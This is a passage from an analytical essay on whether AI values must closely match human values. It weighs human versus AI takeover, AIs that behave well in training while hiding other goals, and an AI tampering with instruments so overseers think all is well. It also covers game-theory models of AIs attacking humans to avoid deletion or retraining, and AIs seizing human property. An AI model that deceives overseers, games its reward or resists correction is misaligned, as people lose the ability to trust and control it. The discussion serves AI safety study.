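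Some people think there is a limit to how good a future can be, so that size eventually stops mattering. Even on this view, a small proportion of misery may greatly reduce a future's value. Suppose one star's worth of happiness gets a future halfway to the limit, and one star's worth of misery subtracts the same amount. A civilisation with happy people around every reachable star and misery around one would then lose about half its value.

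These results concern moral theories, and nobody has measured whether real futures follow the toy model. A ruler who cares about people's freedom probably cares about their happiness too, so good scores may occur together more often than they would if the factors were independent. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, below 1 per cent of what it might be. He later moved close to 10 per cent, then settled on 5 to 10 per cent. He revised these figures because of philosophical arguments, not new observations.

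Even if he is right, a wide range of futures could be acceptable, because the future only has to be one that others could live with. Most people could live very happily in the common-sense utopia. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse himself warns against picturing a future as barren because it achieves only a tiny fraction of the best feasible value. Our own world without its pain and harm might be such a future. Some philosophers would be disappointed if a ruler never settled other galaxies, but his subjects might have no complaint.

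### Whether abundance would make a ruler generous

Selfish wants may take few resources to satisfy. A man who owned a galaxy could give himself every luxury with a tiny part of it, and might use the rest to help other people even if he cared about them only slightly. Moorhouse and MacAskill take this argument seriously, but whether it works depends on how quickly each of his wants weakens as it is satisfied.

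Let c be what a ruler keeps and g what he gives away. One ruler maximises ln c + 0.001g, so each extra unit he keeps matters less to him, while each unit he gives always matters the same small amount. Another maximises ln c + 0.06 ln g, so each extra unit he gives matters less to him in the same way as each extra unit he keeps. A third wants as many shrines to himself as possible, and each new shrine matters to him as much as the one before.

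| | Share given away from 1,000 units | Share given away from 1,000,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Steady interest in giving | 0% | 99.9% |
| Fading interest in giving | 6% | 6% |
| Shrines | 0% | 0% |

Only the first ruler becomes more generous as he gets richer. Today's billionaires look more like the second. *Convergence and Compromise* estimates that they have about $16 trillion in total, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. This is weak evidence about how a ruler with a galaxy would behave, since billionaires still have rivals and many wishes that money can't yet satisfy. Some also give for the sake of their reputation, which such a ruler would not need.

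A reader who replied to Forethought's essay on human and AI takeover argues that people's wants are never satisfied. Two hundred years ago, for example, it would have been laughable to call air conditioning a basic need. The first ruler in the table would also always like more for himself, but he gives away nearly everything because he wants other people to have it more than he wants it himself.

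A ruler with unlimited power may give people things they don't want. Some people would pursue ideological goals however wealthy they became, and a ruler who used a galaxy's resources to spread his religion might consider himself very generous.

### Whether a secure ruler would be kinder

In the Forethought essay, Tom Davidson suggests that ruthless people often behave badly because they gain from it, so a man who already ruled the world and had every material comfort would have less reason to mistreat anyone. History gives this some support. The Ottoman sultans mostly stopped killing their brothers once the rules of succession changed. Leopold's officials took hostages because he wanted rubber, which a ruler with good enough machines could get without taking hostages.

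But kindness can also be a means to an end. A reader who replied to the Forethought essay points out that most conquerors had practical reasons to get along with some people. Hitler tried to protect his inner circle while pursuing genocide against others, probably because he needed its cooperation. The reader finds it plausible that Hitler would have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity if he could easily have replaced people with whatever he preferred. Similarly, when farmers bought tractors, they no longer had a reason to overwork their horses, and most of them stopped keeping horses.

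Another reader replies that once people are physically comfortable, most of what they want involves other people. A tyrant may want everyone to love him or to cower before him, but either way he needs them alive. The first reader answers that the prospect of cowering subjects is little comfort, and that AI companions might be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than human ones. The second doubts that most people would settle for them. Both admit that nobody has direct evidence, because no human being has ever had so much power.

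If a ruler enjoyed cruelty or wanted revenge, security would only remove the risks that might have held him back.

### Human takeover and AI takeover

In a January 2025 essay that he calls a rough research note, Davidson asks whether it would be worse for a human or an AI to take over the world. He leans towards thinking that the human would be worse.

Davidson began by comparing the average human with the average AI. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and everyday life often does too, because nobody can watch a person all the time or read their thoughts. Developers can monitor an AI much more closely during training and repeatedly reward it for being honest and kind. Davidson found the AI systems of the time nicer, more patient and more honest than people, and he expected future ones to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly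 chosen human would.

But a random human or AI would probably not seize power, so Davidson compares the ones that would. As a made-up example, suppose that moral decency follows a bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for humans. For AIs, the average is 1, and the standard deviation is 3 because we know much less about what they will value. If only those who score below −2 seize power, the AIs that do so average about −3.6 and the humans about −2.4, even though the average AI is more decent than the average human.

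Davidson draws a graph of this kind and then partly retracts it. He argues that whether someone seizes power depends less on his long-term goals than on whether he respects the law, property and other people's freedom. If an AI took over, that would be strong evidence that its developers had failed to make it cooperative, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it good aims. He also expects an AI's aims to be recognisable to humans, because he thinks people and AIs divide the world into similar concepts.

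Human usurpers would not be typical either. Davidson expects them to be self-obsessed, with *dark triad* traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). They may also be sadistic or vengeful, which he thinks is less likely in an AI. They are more likely than an AI to make enormous mistakes, though a human who followed an AI's advice could avoid them as well as the AI could.

Davidson's main reservation is that developers may train future systems mostly on automated tasks that reward getting things done, and do much less to reward kindness. Such an AI might use the future for something of little value to humans, although he still expects some good to come of it.

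Several readers reject his starting point. They argue that an AI clever enough to take over would behave well in training whatever its goals were, because it would know that its developers would correct bad behaviour. This is the same confound, with developers in place of police and neighbours. Another reader asks whether there is any evidence that an AI would behave badly if someone tricked it into believing it already controlled the world. That test would be useful, but like unplugging a shop's camera, it would work only if the subject believed the check was gone.

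Other readers think an AI is much more likely than a human ruler to cause human extinction, since few people want that. One adds that a terrible ruler, unlike extinction, leaves survivors who can still hope for something better. Another argues that a human ruler would need sleep and other people's affection, and would eventually die. Somebody replies that a ruler with powerful AI might manage without sleep and even become immortal.

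One reader thinks Davidson is right if giving AIs good values turns out to be easy, and wrong if it turns out to be hard. If it is hard, an AI takeover is both more likely and worse. The comparison then depends mostly on a question about AI training that we can't answer by studying human rulers.

Davidson's best-supported claim is that human usurpers are unlikely to be typical people. His impression of AI systems is also evidence, but it comes from systems that people were supervising. Any claim about what either kind of usurper would do after winning is conjecture.

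### Whether reflection would bring people together

People who disagree about unfamiliar futures might come to agree if they thought about them long enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that a surprising number of people who read drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* were optimistic even about a global dictator. These readers thought that, under the right conditions, the dictator would work out what was truly valuable and then want to bring it about.

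Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that AI advisers could clear up many factual mistakes, and that some moral disagreements would disappear as a result. But they think people have done very little moral reflection so far. With much more of it, values that are now similar may diverge, just as two people who walk in different directions from the same spot are still close together after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

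If there are no objective moral facts, nothing in particular brings the two walkers back together. Even if both became classical utilitarians, they would still have to agree on which experiences were best, out of a vast number that nobody has ever had. If there are objective moral facts, people are more likely to agree about them, but they might find the truth so alien that they would not want to act on it. Alexander worries only about the first possibility. He writes that anyone who believes in objective ethics should "just do the thing that's actually ethical".

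A ruler would also have to want to follow his reflections wherever they led. A man may suspect that after countless years of thought he would see no reason to put his partner ahead of a stranger, but he will probably still buy her a birthday present.

Surveys find that values tend to become more secular and more concerned with self-expression as countries grow richer, which is some evidence for convergence. But Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest several explanations that give no reason to expect convergence to continue. Liberal countries won the Second World War and the Cold War but might have lost either, and international trade may have rewarded countries for becoming more alike.

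They see more promise in bargaining. If most people wanted the common-sense utopia and a few wanted as much happiness as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. People make such bargains when each side has something the other can't take. A single ruler with unlimited power would have no need to bargain, so the minority would get its galaxies only if he chose to give them.

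The computer engineer Wei Dai, in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, suggests that people's values might fail before reflection could help. Machine-learning systems often go wrong in cases unlike the ones they learned from, and he sees no reason to think that human values are any different. Even an AI that served people faithfully might give them so much power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up. This kind of failure is well documented in machines, but Dai extends it to human values by analogy.

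Wei Dai counts moral and philosophical reflection among the safety mechanisms people already have. A reader replied that he felt the opposite, because reflection can lead anywhere and low-level instincts keep it in check. Someone may conclude from a grand theory that he should kill a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, but feel instinctively that killing so many is wrong. That instinct may do less to restrain a ruler who kills from a distance, as Leopold did.

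## What follows for how exactly an AI's values must be set

Grace argues that an AI's values could differ somewhat from ours without disaster. This could mean that an AI whose values fell within the range of human values would run the future no worse than another human being would, or that it would run the future acceptably. Nobody knows how people would behave with unlimited power, which weakens the second claim but not the first. Grace argues only for the first, but anyone who wants to be reassured about AI needs the second.

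### Testing the two claims

We can compare a person with an AI that has the same values without knowing how much of human decency is due to checks. Suppose a man and an AI have exactly the same values, and either could take charge with nobody able to stop them. Checks may have hidden something ugly in the man's values, but then the AI's values have the same ugliness, so neither is the worse choice.

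Suppose that a fraction p of human value systems would lead to an acceptable future if their holders had no checks on them. A person chosen at random would then be an acceptable ruler with probability p, and so would an AI with that person's values. The comparative claim is true whatever p is, but the absolute claim is true only if p is high, which conduct under ordinary checks cannot show. Someone who thinks p is high has to rely on other evidence, such as what people do with a stranger's wallet or how they treat a slave, but nobody in those cases had anything like unlimited power.

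The confound supports Grace's premise that human values differ. People who act alike under strong checks may care about very different things, like the five people who all left the bicycle alone, so the region of human values is probably larger than everyday conduct suggests. This gives developers a larger target, but one that includes values that would make worse rulers. If the premise were false and everyone would agree after enough thought, the region would shrink to a point, and an AI would need to have exactly those values or reflect in a way that led it to them.

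Grace's comparison also requires that an AI's values, taken together, resemble those of a whole person. An AI could have the ambition of the most driven person alive, the patience of the most patient and the sympathy of the most callous. Each of these is within the human range, but perhaps nobody has ever had all three, so the comparison would not cover such an AI.

Her claim is also about averages, so it depends on where in the region the AI's values are likely to fall. Suppose that nine people in ten would produce a future worth 60 if they ruled, and the tenth would produce one worth −50. A randomly chosen ruler is then worth 49 on average. An AI that was equally likely to have either kind of values would be worth only 5, even though its values would be human. Developers will presumably aim for the better kind, which could make the AI a better choice than a random person, but that reassurance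 depends on their aim as well as on the region.

### One ruler or many

Even if the comparative claim is true, the alternative to rule by an AI is more likely to be billions of people who restrain one another than a single human ruler.

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use a simple model to compare one superintelligent AI with many. Suppose that any such AI has an even chance of sharing human aims. If there is only one, humanity has an even chance of surviving. If there are many and they bargain, about half will share human aims and get about half of the resources, so humanity survives with that half. A cautious person would prefer this to an even chance of having everything or nothing.

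They point out several weaknesses in the model. The AIs might fight instead of bargaining, and the hostile ones might find it easy to destroy humanity whatever the others did. Making an AI share human aims might also leave it less capable, and so weaken its bargaining position.

An AI exactly as good as a random human ruler could still be a good deal worse than the world it replaced. Suppose half of all human value systems were acceptable, and the worth of a share of the future rose with its square root, so that half of the future was worth about 0.71 of the whole. One random ruler would then be worth 0.5 on average, and a peaceful bargain among many people would be worth about 0.71.

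An AI ruler should sometimes be compared with a single human ruler rather than with a world in which many people hold power. If a general could use AI to seize power next year, stopping the AI from taking over for itself would not keep power spread among many people. Even when many people hold power, the world isn't acceptable to everyone in it, as the history of slavery shows.

### When a small error stays small

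Some of Grace's critics make a reply that doesn't involve checks. They accept that some small errors in an AI's values would be harmless, but they expect AIs to have errors that are small in a different sense.

The harmless kind is easy to define. Let U(s) be the score a person gives to an outcome s, and V(s) the score the AI gives it. Suppose that the two scores never differ by more than e, for any possible outcome. Let b be the outcome the person likes best, and let a be the one the AI chooses because it has the highest V. Then

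U(a) ≥ V(a) − e ≥ V(b) − e ≥ U(b) − 2e.

The first step holds because the AI's score for a can exceed the person's by at most e. The middle step holds because the AI scored a at least as high as b. The last holds because the AI's score for b can fall short of the person's by at most e. So the person loses at most 2e by letting the AI choose. If e is 3, for example, she might score two futures 80 and 75 while the AI scores them 77 and 78. The AI picks the one she likes less, and she loses 5, which is within the limit of 6.

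This limit holds however powerful the AI is and however many outcomes it can choose from. It also leaves a lot of room for error if the future only has to be acceptable. Suppose the best feasible future scores 100 and a person could live with any that scored 40 or more. The AI could then be wrong by as much as 30 about every possible outcome and she would still be safe, because 2e would be no more than 60. If all errors were like this, developers would only need to set an AI's values roughly.

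The dangerous kind of error in an AI's values is tiny in most situations and enormous in a few. Suppose developers train an AI to produce results people approve of, and people judge the results by what their cameras and instruments show. Results that look good usually are good, so in ordinary situations the AI scores its options about right. But it also gives a high score to tampering with the instruments so that people believe all is well when it isn't.

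Suppose an AI scores a million possible outcomes exactly as a person would, except for the tampering, which the person scores at −100 and the AI at 1,000. The average error is only about 0.001. Yet an AI that can compare all million outcomes will choose the tampering every time, while a weak AI that compares ten at random will come across it about once in 100,000 attempts. Greater power therefore makes this kind of error worse, as in the earlier argument about extreme optimisation, whereas the 2e limit is the same for weak and powerful AIs.

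It also matters whether a rare error scores a future too low or too high. If the AI scored one excellent future far too low, it would choose another, and the person would lose only the difference in value between the two. But an AI that searches for high scores will tend to find the outcomes it has overrated.

The critics also answer Grace's comparison with faces. Image generators make convincing faces because they imitate examples. If someone instead searches for the image that a face-recognising program rates as most face-like, the result doesn't look like a face. Developers who want an AI to outdo humans have no examples of superhuman success for it to imitate, so they may need to make it search for high scores instead.

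### Whether human differences are the harmless kind

Grace's critics class the differences between human beings as harmless. They presume that everyone would dislike the tampering if they knew about it. If they are right, that would support much of what Grace says, because an AI that differed from us only as people differ from one another would be safe to put in charge.

But someone can object to tampering with their own instruments without objecting to tampering with other people's. A selfish ruler would be furious if his ministers fooled him but happy to fool his subjects. He and his subjects would both condemn deception, yet they would score the same outcome in opposite ways.

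In the bicycle model, if one person gives other people's losses a weight of 0.6 and another gives them none, their scores for any act differ by 0.6 times the loss it causes to others. The difference is 1.2 when a bicycle's owner loses 2, and 1.2 million when other people lose 2 million. No fixed e bounds this difference unless something limits the harm that either person can do.

In ordinary life, checks provide that limit. Most people never get the chance to do anything that would cost others 2 million, and the penalties stop many of them from taking even the bicycle. Two neighbours can therefore seem from their conduct to disagree only slightly, when they disagree slightly about the few outcomes within their reach and enormously about the rest. Conduct under checks cannot show that human differences are in the harmless class, for much the same reason it cannot show that the region of human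 values is acceptable.

Some differences between people's values are probably harmless. If two people both care about everyone else, but one slightly prefers music and the other sport, either could probably live very well in the other's ideal future. An AI that differed from us in that way would not be a great worry. But to know that most people differ only in that way, we would need to know how they rank outcomes that would be terrible for others and convenient for themselves.

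### Law in place of shared values

If people are tolerable to one another largely because of the checks on them, we might extend those checks to AIs instead of trying to perfect the AIs' values. In the bicycle model, a person leaves the bicycle alone if w is at least (1 − F)/2, where F is the expected penalty. Suppose developers aim for an AI with w = 0.6. With no checks, the AI needs a w of at least 0.5, so developers can undershoot by only 0.1. A modest expected penalty of 0.4 lowers the minimum to 0.3, which triples the allowable error to 0.3.

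This helps only while the check holds. In 2026, AI agents being tested broke into outside organisations' computer systems, so existing checks can fail even against AIs far too weak to overpower humanity.

Robin Hanson argues in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that people worry too much about whether future robots will share their values. He is replying to the philosopher David Chalmers, who warned that an AI neutral about some human values would not, in the long run, produce a world that fitted them. Hanson thinks our distant ancestors had good reason to fear strangers, because they could keep the peace only with people they knew. Since then people have developed trade, contracts, laws and treaties. Strangers can use these without wanting the same things, as long as they understand one another's language and know what behaviour to expect.

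Similar values can even make matters worse. Hanson says that if you want a house with a sea view, you should hope your rich neighbours prefer mountains, because then they won't outbid you. He considers war and theft more serious problems, but he thinks people prevent them mainly by making commitments and monitoring one another, and much less by sympathy. He does not claim that values make no difference.

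Hanson also compares choosing robots with choosing a country to move to. You would want a place where you could prosper and were unlikely to be robbed, and you would hardly start by studying a survey of its inhabitants' values. Once robots became far more capable than people, you would be more like someone choosing where to retire. Your work would be worth little, but you could live well on your savings if the locals respected your property.

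Grace partly agrees with Hanson in her reply to him. She thinks shared values would be far better in principle, since trading with the world economy is very different from having it aim above all at your happiness. But she also thinks law will rightly get more attention, because people can check whether a powerful agent is following a simple rule much more easily than they can check what it values. For example, it is hard to find out whether a company gives its workers proper toilet breaks, but nearly impossible to find out whether its policy on toilet breaks is the best one by some agreed set of values.

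She adds that most people will not build the AI and will have to trust whoever did, much as they trust a government. A rule they can verify, she argues, is worth more to them than the maker's assurance that the AI means well. The confound is one reason to agree with her. If conduct under checks is weak evidence of values, people are better off relying on something they can observe, such as whether an AI has kept a rule so far.

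Grace makes an exception for the case where one AI becomes so powerful so quickly that only its programmers have any say. Its values would then matter most. Rules matter more if AIs improve in steps and, for a long time, no single one outgrows the rest of society.

Barnett, who would give even unaligned AIs some control of the future, explains how trade could make up for a difference in values. A person might hire an AI that cares only about paperclips. The AI does the work and spends its wages on paperclips, and both are better off without either coming to care about what the other wants. A highly skilled AI could earn high wages, so it would have little reason to risk a violent takeover that might fail. Barnett expects people to live comfortably on their capital and existing legal privileges, as old people do now.

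### Giving AIs legal rights or legal training

One legal proposal from 2026 would use law as a check on AIs, and another from that year would make law part of their values.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They begin with a game in which humans and a partly misaligned AI can each attack or ignore the other. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

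| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each ends up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects its owners to delete or retrain it if they can.

Salib and Goldstein also consider a right not to be deleted. Under one set of payoffs, this right leads the AI to obey while humans exploit its labour, and nobody attacks. But if people became kinder and left the AI alone, they would be in danger, because its payoff would be 3,000 for staying peaceful and 5,000 for attacking.

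Contracts give both sides something to lose. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side if both keep their word, and less if either cheats. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade has this effect on people, including a randomised trial in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

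In their calculation, an exchange in the distant future is worth as much as one today. They say that impatience would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed, but this is true only if the impatience is very slight. If each exchange counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, all future exchanges together are worth 3/0.01, or 300, and no number of them makes peace more attractive than attack. Trade is more attractive only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent per exchange. That is possible if exchanges are frequent, but an impatient AI might still attack.

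The model also assumes that people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that this could remain true even if AIs were better at everything. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of billable work, so she pays an accountant $300 instead. Similarly, an AI that cared only about discovering prime numbers might hire people to look after its computers. Salib and Goldstein admit that this isn't guaranteed, because an AI can copy itself and so may not be short of time. Even people with something to sell might not earn enough from it to live on. Hanson remarks that after cars arrived, most horses' work was no longer worth even what it cost to keep them alive.

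Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, proposes that developers use law to teach AIs how to behave, and not only to penalise bad results. He thinks law suits this because it offers a vast number of worked cases, and because lawyers agree about what is legal more often than people agree about what is right. An AI trained this way would not blackmail a hotel owner to get its user a cheaper room, even if the user didn't mind.

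If the training worked, the AI would have internalised respect for law and would keep to it whether or not anyone could enforce it. Boeglin rejects another scholar's prediction that companies will build robots to minimise their legal liability rather than to behave morally. While the courts were working, an AI that had internalised respect for law would be hard to tell from outside from one that only avoided liability, because both would have reason to obey the law.

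However, one of Boeglin's concessions weakens this advantage. Because there are too many laws for anyone to obey them all, he suggests that an AI could concentrate on those that carry meaningful sanctions and that authorities regularly enforce. This is sensible for an assistant that books hotel rooms, but an AI that had learned to judge laws by how well people enforced them might conclude that none of them mattered much once nobody could enforce them against it.

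Boeglin also accepts that law leaves many choices open, and says this would be quite a forceful objection if AIs regularly acted on their own. But he expects most of them to act for some person or company for the foreseeable future. We therefore learn little from his proposal about an AI that had taken control, the case where its values would matter most.

### People with nothing to offer and no means to resist

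Hume's weaker creatures kept only what human beings let them keep. People might be in a similar position if AIs became powerful enough. Carlsmith thinks Hanson assumes too readily that legal and social incentives will still protect people from violence when AIs hold most of the hard power. Cappelen and colleagues make a similar point about deterrence. It keeps the peace between states partly because each can hurt the other, but it is unclear what people could threaten a vastly stronger AI with.

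For this reason, Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to AIs of moderate power, which would run a real risk by attacking. They accept that an AI strong enough to reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from people, and that in that case the rights they propose would provide no safety.

People would then depend on the AI's values again. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that partly human values would probably not be enough once an AI could cut people out of its decisions. An AI that behaves well 95 per cent of the time is not necessarily 95 per cent nice. It may also care about people in the wrong way. People who want to conserve nature might still eliminate mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to conserve humanity might change us to suit its other preferences. Even an AI that wanted free people to get what they want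 could count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes.

They offer these as illustrations, not predictions. None refutes Grace's comparative claim, which concerns an AI with fully human values. But the examples do suggest that developers could miss the region of human values while appearing to come close, since an AI with several recognisably human drives might still lack the one that protects people.

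Hanson answers the problem of unequal power by arguing that AIs will also need protection from one another. If they use the same property law among themselves as they use with people, an AI that robs people weakens the law that protects its own property. The old and frail couldn't defend their savings by force either, yet the young don't usually vote to confiscate them. Barnett adds that newer models will make each AI obsolete, so AIs may not want to set a precedent for robbing anyone who has become weak.

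The temptation to rob people could shrink over time, which strengthens this answer. Taking everything people own would double the AIs' wealth if people owned half of everything, but would add only about 1 per cent if people owned a hundredth, and that might not justify any damage to the AIs' own law. People will start out owning nearly everything, so the most dangerous time may be when AIs are strong enough to take that wealth but have not yet earned much of their own.

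It also requires the AIs to remain divided. One reader of Carlsmith's essay argues that they would, by analogy with clever people, who could in principle combine to defeat everybody else but don't think of themselves as a group and have little to gain by it. Another reader replies that if most AIs were indifferent to people, the result might be much the same even without an alliance.

The greater difficulty is that AIs could keep property law for themselves and make an exception for humans. AIs that might become obsolete would have reason to protect obsolete AIs, but none would expect to become human. Virginian law made a similar exception for enslaved people. Hanson's advice is partly a defence against such an exception. He wants people and robots to live intermingled, under institutions that make as few formal distinctions between them as possible, so that many alliances include both. That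 would make the exception harder to adopt, but AIs that no longer needed human allies could still adopt it if their values allowed it.
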